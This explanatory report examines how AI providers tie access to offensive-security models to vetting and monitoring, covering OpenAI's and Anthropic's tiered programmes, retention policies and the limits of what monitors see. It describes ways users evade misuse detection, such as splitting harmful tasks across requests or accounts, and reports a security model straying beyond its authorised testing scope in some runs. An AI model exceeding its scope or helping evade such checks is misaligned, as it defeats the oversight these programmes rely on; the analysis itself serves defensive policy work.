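# Making access to AI models depend on monitoring of their use, when monitors see only part of it

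## What does it mean to make AI access depend on how it is used?

Under conditional access, a company lets a customer use an AI model only for agreed purposes, and only if the customer accepts some checking of that use. The company, called the provider, decides who may use the model and is usually also its developer. The customer is the person or organisation that holds the account and has accepted the provider's terms. Providers have most reason to set such terms when one ability has both good and bad uses. For example, a model that finds weaknesses in computer networks helps both the people who defend a network and anyone who wants to break in.

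Suppose a security firm does penetration testing. Its clients pay it to attack their networks and find weaknesses before criminals do. The firm wants a model that will answer hacking questions that an AI provider's ordinary service refuses. The provider agrees, on the condition that the firm uses the model only against networks whose owners have consented.

### From the request to its end use

One of the firm's testers gives the model the login page of a client's payroll system and asks for a way past it. The tester is the end user, meaning whoever sends requests or uses the answers. The request goes out under the firm's account and may pass through an intermediary, which is a cloud platform, reseller or application between the customer and the model. The model's answer, perhaps a short program, returns by the same route. The tester then runs the program against the payroll system. This is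 the end use, and it happens on machines the provider has no connection to.

The provider can best establish who is asking before it opens an account, when it can request a company registration, the names of staff and proof that the firm does the work it claims to do. After that, it mostly sees a login or an access key (a long password that software sends with each request), which identifies the account but not the person using it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes offering the most capable systems through hosted interfaces or structured agreements, with identity, logging and revocation, so that all access can be traced to an accountable party. In the example, that party is the firm, and the provider needs the firm's records to identify the tester.

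A model ordinarily has to receive a request in readable form, so someone who handles the request could examine it, although that may be the cloud platform rather than the model provider. Even the full text can leave out the most important fact. For example, a request to get past a login page reads the same whether or not the page's owner has consented.

How the answer is used is the hardest thing to check. The provider can only infer it, for instance when the tester returns with an error message from the payroll system and asks for a corrected program. If the first program works, the tester may not write again.

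Real chains are often longer than this one. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes end users who reach a model directly from its developer, through distribution platforms, or through downstream developers, the companies that build products on somebody else's model. One company can hold several of these roles. If the security firm sold its own testing product built on the model, the firm's clients would be the end users, and the provider might not know any of their names. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that several such companies may work in sequence or in parallel, and that none of them controls the whole chain. According to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), each party can generally see only the components it manages itself. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls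 this limit the "accountability horizon". These papers describe how the chain is built, but they don't measure how much use goes unseen.

### Why a hosted model can carry conditions

A model consists of weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the ways developers can share a model, from most closed to most open. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can interact with the model. The next levels allow use through a single application, then through an API (an interface that lets a customer's software send requests), then through an API that also permits fine-tuning, which is further training for the customer's own needs. At the open end, the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download and run them, and some developers also publish the training data and code.

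The case for attaching conditions to hosted use comes from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). A trained model is a file that people can inspect, copy and share, but a host can let customers use the model without giving them the file or the information needed to rebuild it. Because every request goes through the host's computers, the host can require a login, watch for forbidden uses, limit the number of requests, change the rules and close accounts.

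Shevlane argues that developers can't limit people to the good uses of a model by publishing only part of it, because with practical know-how, people either know too little to use the technology at all or know enough to use it as they please. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft worried about offensive replies and published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot didn't work without that code, but users who found a substitute online had the whole thing.

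A developer also cannot take back weights it has published. It can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but it cannot directly see what happens on other people's machines. Sites that host downloads can remove a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a real barrier for casual wrongdoers, but determined ones can still find copies stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot make users install a correction, whereas the host of a closed model can correct it for everyone at once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the spread of risk after weights are released as irreversible, and adds that safeguards are relatively easy to remove.

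Revocation, which means ending a customer's access as the penalty for a breach, therefore works only on a hosted model. Even there, it stops future requests but does not affect answers the customer already has. Once the security firm has received a working attack program, that program is information in Shevlane's sense, and the firm can still keep it, forward it or sell it after its account is closed.

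A user who collects enough of a model's answers may be able to copy some of its abilities. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out that a bad actor might recreate a model by training another one on answers taken from its API. They add that refusals might keep the most dangerous abilities out of the copy. Refusals offer less protection when the provider has relaxed them for an approved customer, because the customer can then collect the dangerous answers too.

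How much revocation hurts a customer also depends on what it can get elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lead of the best closed models over the best downloadable ones at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. If that is about right, a firm that loses access and switches to a downloadable model is set back by some months.

An obvious objection is that this leaves a private company deciding who may use a powerful technology. Shevlane takes the objection seriously and replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access or make the decisions themselves. He also doubts that open release distributes this power, because it lets each user do as they like without giving anyone a say over what others do.

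### Three ways to break the terms

Diversion is any use of the model or its answers that the provider did not approve. The following cases all involve the same security firm.

A contractor who sometimes works for the firm borrows a colleague's login and uses the model for his own jobs. This is **diversion of access**, which is use by somebody the provider has not approved. It is a breach even if the jobs are lawful and the owner of every network consents.

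**Diversion of purpose** occurs when an approved user puts the model to a use that was not approved. For example, an employee who is authorized to log in might direct the model at the network of a company that has not hired anyone to test it.

Over a year, the firm stores tens of thousands of the model's answers. A rival of the provider obtains them and trains its own model on them, a technique known as distillation. This is **diversion of outputs**, the use of answers outside the approved setting. Every request that produced those answers may have been honest when a tester sent it.

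The cases can overlap, since the contractor might also attack a stranger's network, but they are worth separating because the evidence for each is in a different place. The account's records may show that a login was borrowed. Whether a network's owner consented is recorded in a contract that the provider may never have seen. The first sign that a model was copied may be a competing product that appears long after the last request.

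### Checks before, during and after

Three kinds of check can enforce the terms, and discussions of AI safeguards often run them together.

*Identity checks* happen before access begins. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling them on the checks that banks must make to know who their customers are. A provider could ask for government identification, search lists of known terrorists and review an applicant's earlier requests. It could also ask how the applicant intends to use the model and compare the answer with a policy on acceptable uses. These checks can establish that the security firm exists and does the work it describes, but not what it will do next month.

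*Automatic blocking* happens while the model is handling a request. A classifier, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful, checks the request, the draft answer or both. To save money and time, a small classifier can screen everything and send doubtful cases to a larger one. When the system finds a problem, it can end the conversation, tell the model to refuse or pass the request to a weaker model. Shah and colleagues describe a trade-off between the share of misuse a detector catches and the number of harmless requests it flags. The security firm is a hard case because its legitimate work consists of attacks. A filter strict enough to stop a criminal would also stop the firm's testers, so the provider has presumably loosened it for them. A patient user can also split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless.

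*End-use monitoring* is checking, during and after access, that the end user and the end use are the approved ones. It compares a customer's conduct over weeks or months with what the customer promised. Drawing on practice in finance, Shah and colleagues list signals such as connections from high-risk countries, more use than the provider expected and a change in who owns the account. They also propose penalties for letting unauthorised people into an account. However, they discuss these measures under "access restrictions" and use "monitoring" mainly for the detection of harmful requests. A provider that says it monitors for misuse may mean either end-use monitoring or the detection of harmful requests.

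Set against the running example, the three checks do quite different work:

| | Contractor borrows the account | Employee attacks without permission | Rival trains on stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Passes, because the firm is genuine | Passes, because the employee belongs to the firm | Passes, because the rival never applied |
| Automatic blocking | Sees ordinary testing requests | May stop a plainly criminal request, but cannot see consent | Sees ordinary testing requests |
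| End-use monitoring | May notice a new location or a jump in volume | May notice a target that is not on the firm's client list | May notice bulk collection, but not a later sale |

Only the bottom row offers much protection against all three, and every entry in that row is qualified with "may". The client list helps only if the provider has asked for one and can read the requests in enough detail to check them against it.

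### The chance of noticing

A provider cannot punish a breach it has not noticed, so a condition is only as strong as the chance of noticing its breach. This detection probability depends on coverage, the share of a customer's use that the monitor can examine, and on the quality of the detector, meaning how often it recognises a diversion in the use it examines.

Suppose the monitor can examine 60% of the security firm's use and recognises 50% of the diversions within that part. If diversions are spread randomly across the firm's use, the detection probability is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. A detector that recognises 90% raises it to 54%. But an employee who knows which 40% of use goes unexamined can do the forbidden work there, and then the detection probability is zero however good the detector is.

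People sometimes arrange their conduct around monitoring they know about, as some bank customers did. American banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and, as Shah and colleagues recount, some customers began to spread their transactions over several days or accounts. Lawmakers responded by making the splitting itself a crime. An AI provider can similarly make lending a login a breach of its terms, whatever the borrower does with it, but it still has to find out that somebody lent the login.

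## How do providers tie access to approved uses?

A ban on lending a login is usually one clause in a longer agreement that covers a customer from application to loss of the account. OpenAI publishes such an agreement for its cybersecurity programme, now called Daybreak. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the programme began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber, and OpenAI later planned to extend it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams.

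In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue gives customers general-purpose models with fewer blocks on defensive work, such as analysing malware or investigating a break-in. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specially for security and covers riskier work, such as penetration testing.

The tier matters a great deal to a customer whose job is to attack systems. In its own test, OpenAI gave its models advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several weaknesses into one attack, and counted how many they carried out. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them under ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available through Red, completed 95.0%. The security firm from the earlier example would therefore get little use out of Blue for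 its main business. The test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with routine defence, because it consists of the kind of request that ordinary safeguards are meant to stop.

### From application to approval

A company that wants access fills in an intake form with its identity, a main contact and a description of what it wants to do with the models. The form comes with legal terms. OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Malay version of the application page, includes an English copy of them from August 2026. Under those terms, the company's answers are warranties, meaning that it guarantees by contract that they are true, and a false or misleading answer is a material breach. If the security firm falsely says that it tests only networks whose owners have consented, it is in breach before it sends any requests. OpenAI would have to show that the answer was false, but not that anybody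 had misused the model.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the identity checks that come next. Persona, an outside identity-verification company, contacts the applicant and runs a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate version of the checks that banks make on their customers. OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself, and decides whether the company gets Blue, Red, both or neither. The person who submits the form also has to show government identification. Customers who reach the models through Amazon's cloud platform still need OpenAI's approval.

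According to its help page for Daybreak, OpenAI weighs identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider field of cybersecurity. Because of the last factor, an applicant who passes every identity check and plans only lawful work could still lose out to one whose work OpenAI considers more useful. Buying a commercial plan does not guarantee approval, and support staff cannot overturn a refused verification or explain the checks behind it.

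OpenAI acknowledged on its August 2026 application page that these measures would probably not prevent all misuse, and *Request Daybreak Access*, the version in use in late November, repeats this. On both pages, OpenAI argues that vetting, together with its other safeguards, reduces the risk enough to justify giving more defenders access to risky capabilities.

### What the customer agrees to

Approval covers what customers do with the access as well as who they are. Under the August terms, customers may use it only for legitimate, defensive and authorised security work. They may not use it for what OpenAI calls Cyber Abuse, which includes unauthorised access, password theft, malware and help for sanctioned groups. Penetration testers imitate many of these activities as part of their work, so the terms make an exception for authorised testing, research and education, as long as the work does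 not enable real harm or target live systems without permission. An allowed request therefore often differs from a forbidden one only in whether the network's owner has consented.

The terms also tie access to particular credentials. OpenAI approves an organisation's account number, its access keys and the identities of specific users. The customer may give access only to those of its own personnel who need it. It may not share the credentials with outsiders, and it needs OpenAI's written consent to share or sell access to the capabilities behind them. The customer is responsible for everything done under those credentials. In the example of the contractor who borrowed a colleague's login, the firm would be responsible for his jobs even if it didn't know about them.

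A related rule keeps outside customers away from the model. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* required customers to reserve an entire organisation account or workspace for internal security work. A company that also ran a public chatbot on OpenAI's models therefore needed a separate account for its security team. By late November, OpenAI had relaxed this requirement. Where the necessary controls are available, a company can now turn on Daybreak for a single internal project inside an account that also serves the public. It still may not pass outsiders' requests through Daybreak.

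OpenAI's help page allows customers to test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation, which the security firm has from every client. But the onboarding guide defines "internal-only" use as the work of the customer's own team and excludes "externally offered security services", which are what the firm sells. Read literally, the guide rules the firm out of ordinary Daybreak access. OpenAI directs companies with outward-facing work to a separate partner programme.

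Under that programme, described in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), approved partners can build the models into security products, managed services and work for clients. The partner keeps access to the model, and its client receives the findings. Depending on the job, the partner may also have to define which systems it will test, keep logs and have people oversee the work. A written definition of the systems under test is especially useful to a monitor, which can compare requests with it.

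Government users have narrower terms. Government Trusted Access for Cyber is for approved users doing authorised defensive work that supports an approved government mission, a government environment or government-validated protected infrastructure. They may not use it for offensive operations, general corporate security, commercial product development or resale. A contractor may use it only for the approved government work, so a company that defends both a ministry and a supermarket chain could not use it for the supermarket chain.

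The August terms also require the customer to indemnify OpenAI if someone uses the credentials in violation of the terms and a third party suffers a loss. The customer must then cover the damages and legal costs that OpenAI would otherwise owe, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to agree to an indemnity. The indemnity gives a customer a reason to watch its own staff, but mainly if it expects that somebody could trace the harm back to its account.

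### What happens after approval

The Daybreak controls are off by default, so approval changes nothing until an administrator turns them on for particular users or projects. People who reach the models through their ChatGPT login in OpenAI's coding tool must also switch Daybreak on before making a request, and software that uses the newer models must specify the access tier in the request. This probably makes monitoring easier, since OpenAI can separate requests made with reduced safeguards from a company's ordinary traffic.

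The customer must tell OpenAI in writing if anything in the intake form changes or stops being accurate, and failing to do so is a material breach. It must also notify OpenAI immediately if it knows of, or reasonably suspects, unauthorised use of its credentials or use for a purpose OpenAI has not approved. If the security firm's manager notices the contractor's borrowed login, for example, the firm has to report itself to the company that can cut off its access. The terms do not promise leniency to customers who come forward, so the manager may prefer to deal with it without telling OpenAI.

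OpenAI repeats some checks after access has begun. Individual users had until 1 October 2026 to add a physical security key, a small device that proves the user's identity at login. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, the secret on the key must be impossible to copy, and the key must send signed information about which model of key it is so that OpenAI can confirm it qualifies. A key is harder to share than a password because it has to be physically handed over, but a user can still lend it or log in and let someone else type.

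A user who removes the key or turns off the required security settings can lose access. Even after restoring the settings, the user has to verify their identity again and reapply for access, with no guarantee of approval.

Organisations with Red access must use single sign-on, which routes every login through the company's own identity system, so disabling an employee's account there also ends their access to the model. GPT-6 Cyber, a stronger model that OpenAI released to selected Red customers in November 2026, needs separate approval. By default, its API accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list. Projects with zero data retention generally need an additional safety arrangement.

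Verification checks can fail, so a verified user may not be qualified. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process for individual Blue users, removed access from the affected accounts and asked their owners to apply again. The company apologised and called the fault its own error, but did not say whether anyone unqualified had gained access.

OpenAI also keeps broad powers to act on suspicion. Under the August terms, it has sole discretion to do whatever it considers necessary to protect its services or its business. It can suspend or end access without a refund, demand more documents or assurances, or add new conditions. It does not have to prove a breach first, so it can act on an odd pattern without knowing the explanation. This helps a provider that sees only part of what its customers do, but a false positive could interrupt a customer's work, and the terms do not include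 a right of appeal.

### Which terms can OpenAI check?

These terms differ in how anyone would find out about a breach. OpenAI can check some of them from its own records, and others only with documents or access that the customer provides. For the rest, it relies on the customer's promise. The table sorts the main terms into these three groups. The grouping is an interpretation of the published rules, since OpenAI does not classify them this way.

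| Term | Who can check it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The company exists and the applicant is a real person | OpenAI, with Persona | Identity documents and business records |
| Requests come from an approved account or project | OpenAI | The credentials sent with each request |
| GPT-6 Cyber requests come from an approved network | OpenAI | The network address |
| An individual user has a suitable security key | OpenAI | Signed information from the key |
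| Only staff who need access have it | OpenAI with the customer's help | Staff lists and role assignments |
| The owner of the target has consented | OpenAI with the customer's help | The client's contract, or confirmation from the client |
| No outside customer's requests pass through | OpenAI with the customer's help | The design of the customer's software and its logs |
| The answers in the intake form are still true | OpenAI with the customer's help, apart from what public records show | Updated documents |
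| The customer's real aim is the one it stated | Nobody, at the time of the promise | Later conduct may contradict it |
| The customer reports suspicions at once | Nobody outside the customer | Internal messages, if they ever come to light |
| The customer does not secretly resell the capabilities | Nobody, as long as the resale leaves no trace in the requests | A tip-off, or a product that appears elsewhere |

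The terms that OpenAI can check on its own mostly concern identity and equipment. For the terms that distinguish a penetration test from a crime, it has to rely on the customer's help or statements.

The boundary between these groups can move. OpenAI has the right to demand more documentation, so it can ask to examine a client's contract instead of relying on a promise about consent. It could also require customers to register each target in advance, then compare their requests with the register. That would take up the customer's time and reveal who its clients are, and a dishonest customer could forge the papers. Inspecting every contract would also be slow for a programme with thousands of users, so spot checks seem more practical.

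Some of the enforcement is now built into the model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents a model trained to find weaknesses while staying inside the scope that researchers set. Even when the customer is honest, a model that works for hours on its own can start testing a system nobody meant to test. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, the model went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs without its usual safety instructions, against 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI has also added checks on whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation. But a model that obeys its stated scope offers little protection if the user lies about the scope, as when an employee who wants to attack a stranger's network describes it as a client's.

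### The model from banking

The phrase "know your customer" comes from finance, as do the proposals by Shah and colleagues described earlier. Daybreak follows the same steps as banks, starting with identity documents, then a stated purpose, then continued checks.

AI policy researchers first applied the idea to computing power as well as models. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that companies renting out very large amounts of computing power should verify their customers' identities, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. One reason was that American export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but did not stop Chinese companies from renting them through the cloud.

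The scheme would have applied only above a threshold of computing power, since training the most advanced models takes a lot of it. A cloud company can measure how much computing power a customer rents without reading the customer's data. Access to a finished model is harder to police by volume, because a single answer can cause harm. A volume threshold might help find a rival collecting answers in bulk, but it would miss an employee who needs only one working attack program.

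Banks differ from AI providers in other ways too. A bank executes the transfer it is checking, so it has a record of the amount and the receiving account, but an AI provider has no such record of the end use. Laws also require banks to identify customers and report suspicious activity to the authorities, while Daybreak's rules are terms of a private contract. A customer that OpenAI rejects could apply to another provider, which may not know about the rejection.

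### Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started with a much smaller group of about 50 partners. In April 2026 it gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, so that they could search their own code for weaknesses. It expanded this programme, Project Glasswing, in June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). A separate Cyber Verification Program let vetted security teams use Anthropic's less specialised models with reduced safeguards.

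Choosing partners one by one makes some promises easier to check. If a partner looks for flaws in software it wrote, the provider has little need to check whether the software's owner consented. The provider also has fewer customers to get to know. However, defenders outside the group can't use the model.

Even a provider that was satisfied with its customers could not always decide alone who got access, because the government also restricted some models. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that the Commerce Secretary had cleared Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to trusted defenders again, while a government order still restricted Fable 5, another Anthropic model.

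In October, Anthropic merged the two programmes into one with three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the tiers. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis, and Anthropic aims to answer applications within a few days. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing, and a review may take weeks. Specialized Access is for a small number of organisations that may test systems such as power grids and flight operations, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

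Anthropic requires stricter checks for riskier access. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that Defense Access requires an identity check and a subscription, while Red Team Access requires business verification, phishing-resistant login and controlled credentials. Anthropic also retains data from all three of its access tiers to look for misuse, though some customers are temporarily exempt.

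Anthropic tested what each tier would allow by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated multi-stage attacks five times each. Without approved access, its safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point and the model completed the other four. With Red Team Access, they stopped none and the model completed 34. As in OpenAI's test, the tier that covers penetration testing brings the largest increase in what is allowed, so the decision to admit a customer to that tier matters most. These results come from one benchmark and do not show how often real customers are blocked.

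The security firm would fit Anthropic's wording more easily than OpenAI's, because Red Team Access is explicitly meant for security testing firms as well as internal teams. The firm would still have to limit its work to systems it has authority to assess.

### Who gets in

*Asymmetry by Design*, a June 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes the general case for programmes like these, an approach it calls differential access. A developer can offer low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to riskier ones, and keep the most dangerous for trusted defenders. The aim is to give defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have tools of similar strength.

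Project Glasswing provides some evidence that a lead can be useful. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 vulnerabilities, including some Anthropic itself found in open-source software, have so far been rated high or critical in severity. Punto Informatico reports that just over 9,300 patches have been released so far. The figures come from Anthropic and a survey of its partners, and they aren't compared with what the same teams would have found using other tools. They also suggest that vulnerabilities are now found faster than they are fixed, which limits how much protection the lead provides.

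*Asymmetry by Design* also warns that defenders may refuse the monitoring that society would want. A security team's requests can contain the layout of its network and a list of weaknesses it has not yet repaired, and an attacker who stole those records from the provider could use them to break in. If cautious defenders stay away for this reason, the provider must either leave them without the model or monitor them less. Neither option fits well with a scheme that relies on giving the most careful organisations more access in return for more oversight.

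Vetting may also favour large, established applicants. Individuals can't apply for OpenAI's Red tier or Anthropic's Red Team tier. The partners OpenAI names include Accenture, IBM, Cisco and three of the big accounting firms, though they also include specialist security companies such as SpecterOps. Existing Glasswing members don't need new approval to enter Anthropic's least restricted tier for the models they already use, which gives them an advantage over later applicants.

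Some of those affected have complained. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report that some researchers feel the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use downloadable models with the safeguards removed. That complaint may be fair for independent researchers restricted to Blue, because the tier made little difference to the results on OpenAI's test of advanced requests.

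Providers have practical reasons to prefer organisations to individuals. A company can have staff records, central control of logins and enough money to make an indemnity worth something, while an individual has less evidence to offer and less to lose. But size is a poor guide to trustworthiness. A consultancy with thousands of employees has more people who could misuse a login, and more logins for a criminal to steal, than a firm of six. Favouring the larger applicant makes sense only if its internal controls are good enough to outweigh the added risk, which an identity check does not establish.

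Both companies have tried to widen access. Anthropic's Defense tier is open to smaller security firms, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities. That helps experienced researchers more than newcomers, who have no record yet. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources, which addresses cost but not eligibility. Under OpenAI's partner programme, a small hospital can hire an approved security company to find its weaknesses using the strongest models, without having to pass the vetting itself. A small security firm that used to do the hospital's testing may lose the contract unless it can become a partner too.

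## Which uses can a provider not see?

To check most of these terms, a provider needs a record of what the customer did with the model. The quality of that record depends on the customer's data settings, the route the requests take and where the model runs. The table ranks seven situations from most to least visible and names the kinds of diversion (of access, purpose or outputs) that each could hide. The ranking is an interpretation, and real arrangements often combine several rows.

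| Situation | What the provider can still see | Diversion that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| The provider keeps requests, and its staff may read them | Prompts, answers, alerts, account data, volume and timing | Purpose, if the work looks like approved work |
| The provider keeps requests, but only software examines them | Alerts, account data, volume and timing | Purpose, if nobody can interpret an alert without the text |
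| Software checks each request, then the provider discards it | Alerts about single requests, account data, volume and timing | Purpose, if the misuse shows only across requests; outputs, if the copying is slow |
| A cloud platform holds the requests and does not pass them on | Alerts from any live checks, and whatever the platform reports | All three, if the platform misses them or does not report them |
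| Requests come from users of a customer's application | The application's account and total traffic, with content if the provider keeps it | Access and outputs, because one user's requests mix with everyone else's |
| The model runs on an isolated or classified network | The contract, and whatever the operator reports | All three |
| Answers have left the service | Nothing, unless evidence turns up elsewhere | Outputs, and the end use of any answer |

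### When the provider keeps the requests

By default, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" for most uses of its API. According to its documentation in November 2026, these may contain prompts, responses and information derived from them, such as classifier results. It keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs them to prevent harm.

A reviewer with a month of the security firm's requests could list the networks its testers attacked and ask for the client's contract whenever a network looked odd. The rival who trains a model on a year of stored answers would be harder to investigate, because most of the text would be gone from the provider's records by the time the volume looked suspicious.

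Even when staff are allowed to read requests, they rarely do. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, but its staff cannot read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can get access, for example when automated systems flag something, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. A person therefore usually sees a request only after software has flagged it. If a diversion of purpose looks like approved work and triggers no flag, the possibility of human review does not help detect it.

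Under one arrangement, OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes related designs in which the customer stores the content or controls the encryption keys. Under these designs, OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of an alert but do not see the text that triggered it.

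That is a serious loss for a customer like the security firm. If an alert reports high-severity password theft, OpenAI can't tell from the alert alone whether a client had agreed to it. The firm can send an explanation with extracts from its records, but a dishonest firm can choose which extracts to send. Sai Deep Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on these systems, lists appeals and incidents among their challenges (Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*).

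### When the provider keeps no content

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not keep prompts or outputs after answering a request. OpenAI offers both ZDR and a milder control called Modified Abuse Monitoring, and customers need approval for either.

Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps the customer's content out of the abuse logs but leaves other features unchanged, including those that store conversations for the customer's use. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) does the same and also disables storage in OpenAI's main text interfaces. Some features can still store content when ZDR is on, and under either control OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

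A provider still has some information about a ZDR customer. OpenAI collects account details, usage statistics and billing records, and its existing safety systems check each interaction as it happens. Anthropic's *Covered Models* specifies that live classifiers and enforcement apply to all traffic from customers with temporary ZDR. If the contractor who borrowed a login doubled the account's usual volume, the provider could notice without any stored text, but it would find it much harder to find out later which networks he attacked.

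OpenAI makes customers who turn on either control "responsible for ensuring their users abide by OpenAI's policies". This gives the duty to the party that has the records, which makes sense when the danger comes from a customer's staff or users. But if the customer itself is breaking the terms, the clause relies on that customer to monitor its own conduct. The clause may help OpenAI assign blame after harm is discovered, but it does little to help OpenAI discover it.

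OpenAI can also withdraw these controls from a particular customer for particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it. But it must first notify the customer in writing, which warns a dishonest customer before OpenAI starts keeping records.

### When the requests are somewhere else

Many companies get access to a model through a cloud platform they already use. On Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, customers who want Claude Fable 5 must allow retention and human review of their prompts and the model's answers. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps this content for up to 30 days, has its own staff do any reviewing, and does not share it with the model provider. For some models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps nothing.

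Amazon also offers Claude through a second service, Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the retained data itself. Two customers could therefore use the same model through the same cloud company but be visible to different monitors.

An end-use monitor needs to compare what a customer promised to do with what it did. On Bedrock, if the model provider vets the customer, the provider knows what the customer promised, but AWS has the requests. An AWS reviewer who finds an attack on a payroll system may not know which networks the firm was approved to test. The provider may know, but it doesn't see the attack. Unless the two companies share information, both could do their part carefully and still miss the diversion.

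When a company builds a chatbot on another company's model, the model's provider sees one busy account instead of thousands of people. The system data that OpenAI collects includes profiles of people who access its services directly, such as a customer's staff, but people who use the customer's product have only indirect access. If one of them misuses the model, the provider may have to choose between asking the customer to find that person and cutting off everyone who uses the product. Some companies that build products on Claude can also extend ZDR to their own business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic then has neither the stored text nor a direct view of the user.

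A developer might receive no information from a model on an isolated or classified network. If a ministry ran a model there under terms that allowed only defensive work, the developer would have to rely on the ministry to report an offensive operation, and might also need the ministry's help to shut the model down.

The developer may not know how capable such a system is. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, discusses gains in capability that do not come from the model. One source is restricted material, such as a government's data on undisclosed software vulnerabilities. Outsiders can't examine this material, so they can't easily estimate how much it adds. Goemans and colleagues suggest monitoring after release or testing with national security authorities, though they doubt that lessons from one such collaboration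 would carry over to others.

A provider usually cannot see what happens to an answer after it leaves the service. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that no analysis of a service's own request records can establish whether people behind separate accounts combine their answers elsewhere. The provider needs another kind of evidence, such as a reliable link between accounts and real identities, which vetted programmes partly supply.

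### What one request cannot show

A request that seems harmless by itself can look suspicious beside another. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* relays an example from Axios in which somebody asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either question could be part of an administrator's normal work, but the two together might deserve a closer look. Even so, the security firm's testers would ask both in an ordinary week.

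Other misuse can be noticed only by comparing it with a customer's past behaviour. A request from a stolen login may look exactly like one from its owner, and the first clue may be that the account has started doing a different kind of work. Anthropic argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that stolen credentials are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic, and that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough.

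Anthropic had an interest in making this claim, because it had begun to require data retention for its strongest models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes the dispute, in which OpenAI took the opposite side. OpenAI also accepts that some serious risks appear only across interactions. The companies agreed that a monitor needs the records but disagreed about who should hold them.

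The clearest measurement of what those records add comes from Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. They simulated hacking campaigns, each split across several accounts, mixed them with harmless traffic from coding and web assistants, and compared two monitors that used the same language model as a judge.

The standard monitor judged one conversation at a time. The other gave each request a suspicion score, grouped similar requests from different accounts, and used the language model to examine a group together once enough suspicion had built up. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it. A false positive was a harmless conversation in which the monitor refused a request.

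| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the attack traffic | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times the attack traffic | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times the attack traffic | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times the attack traffic | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

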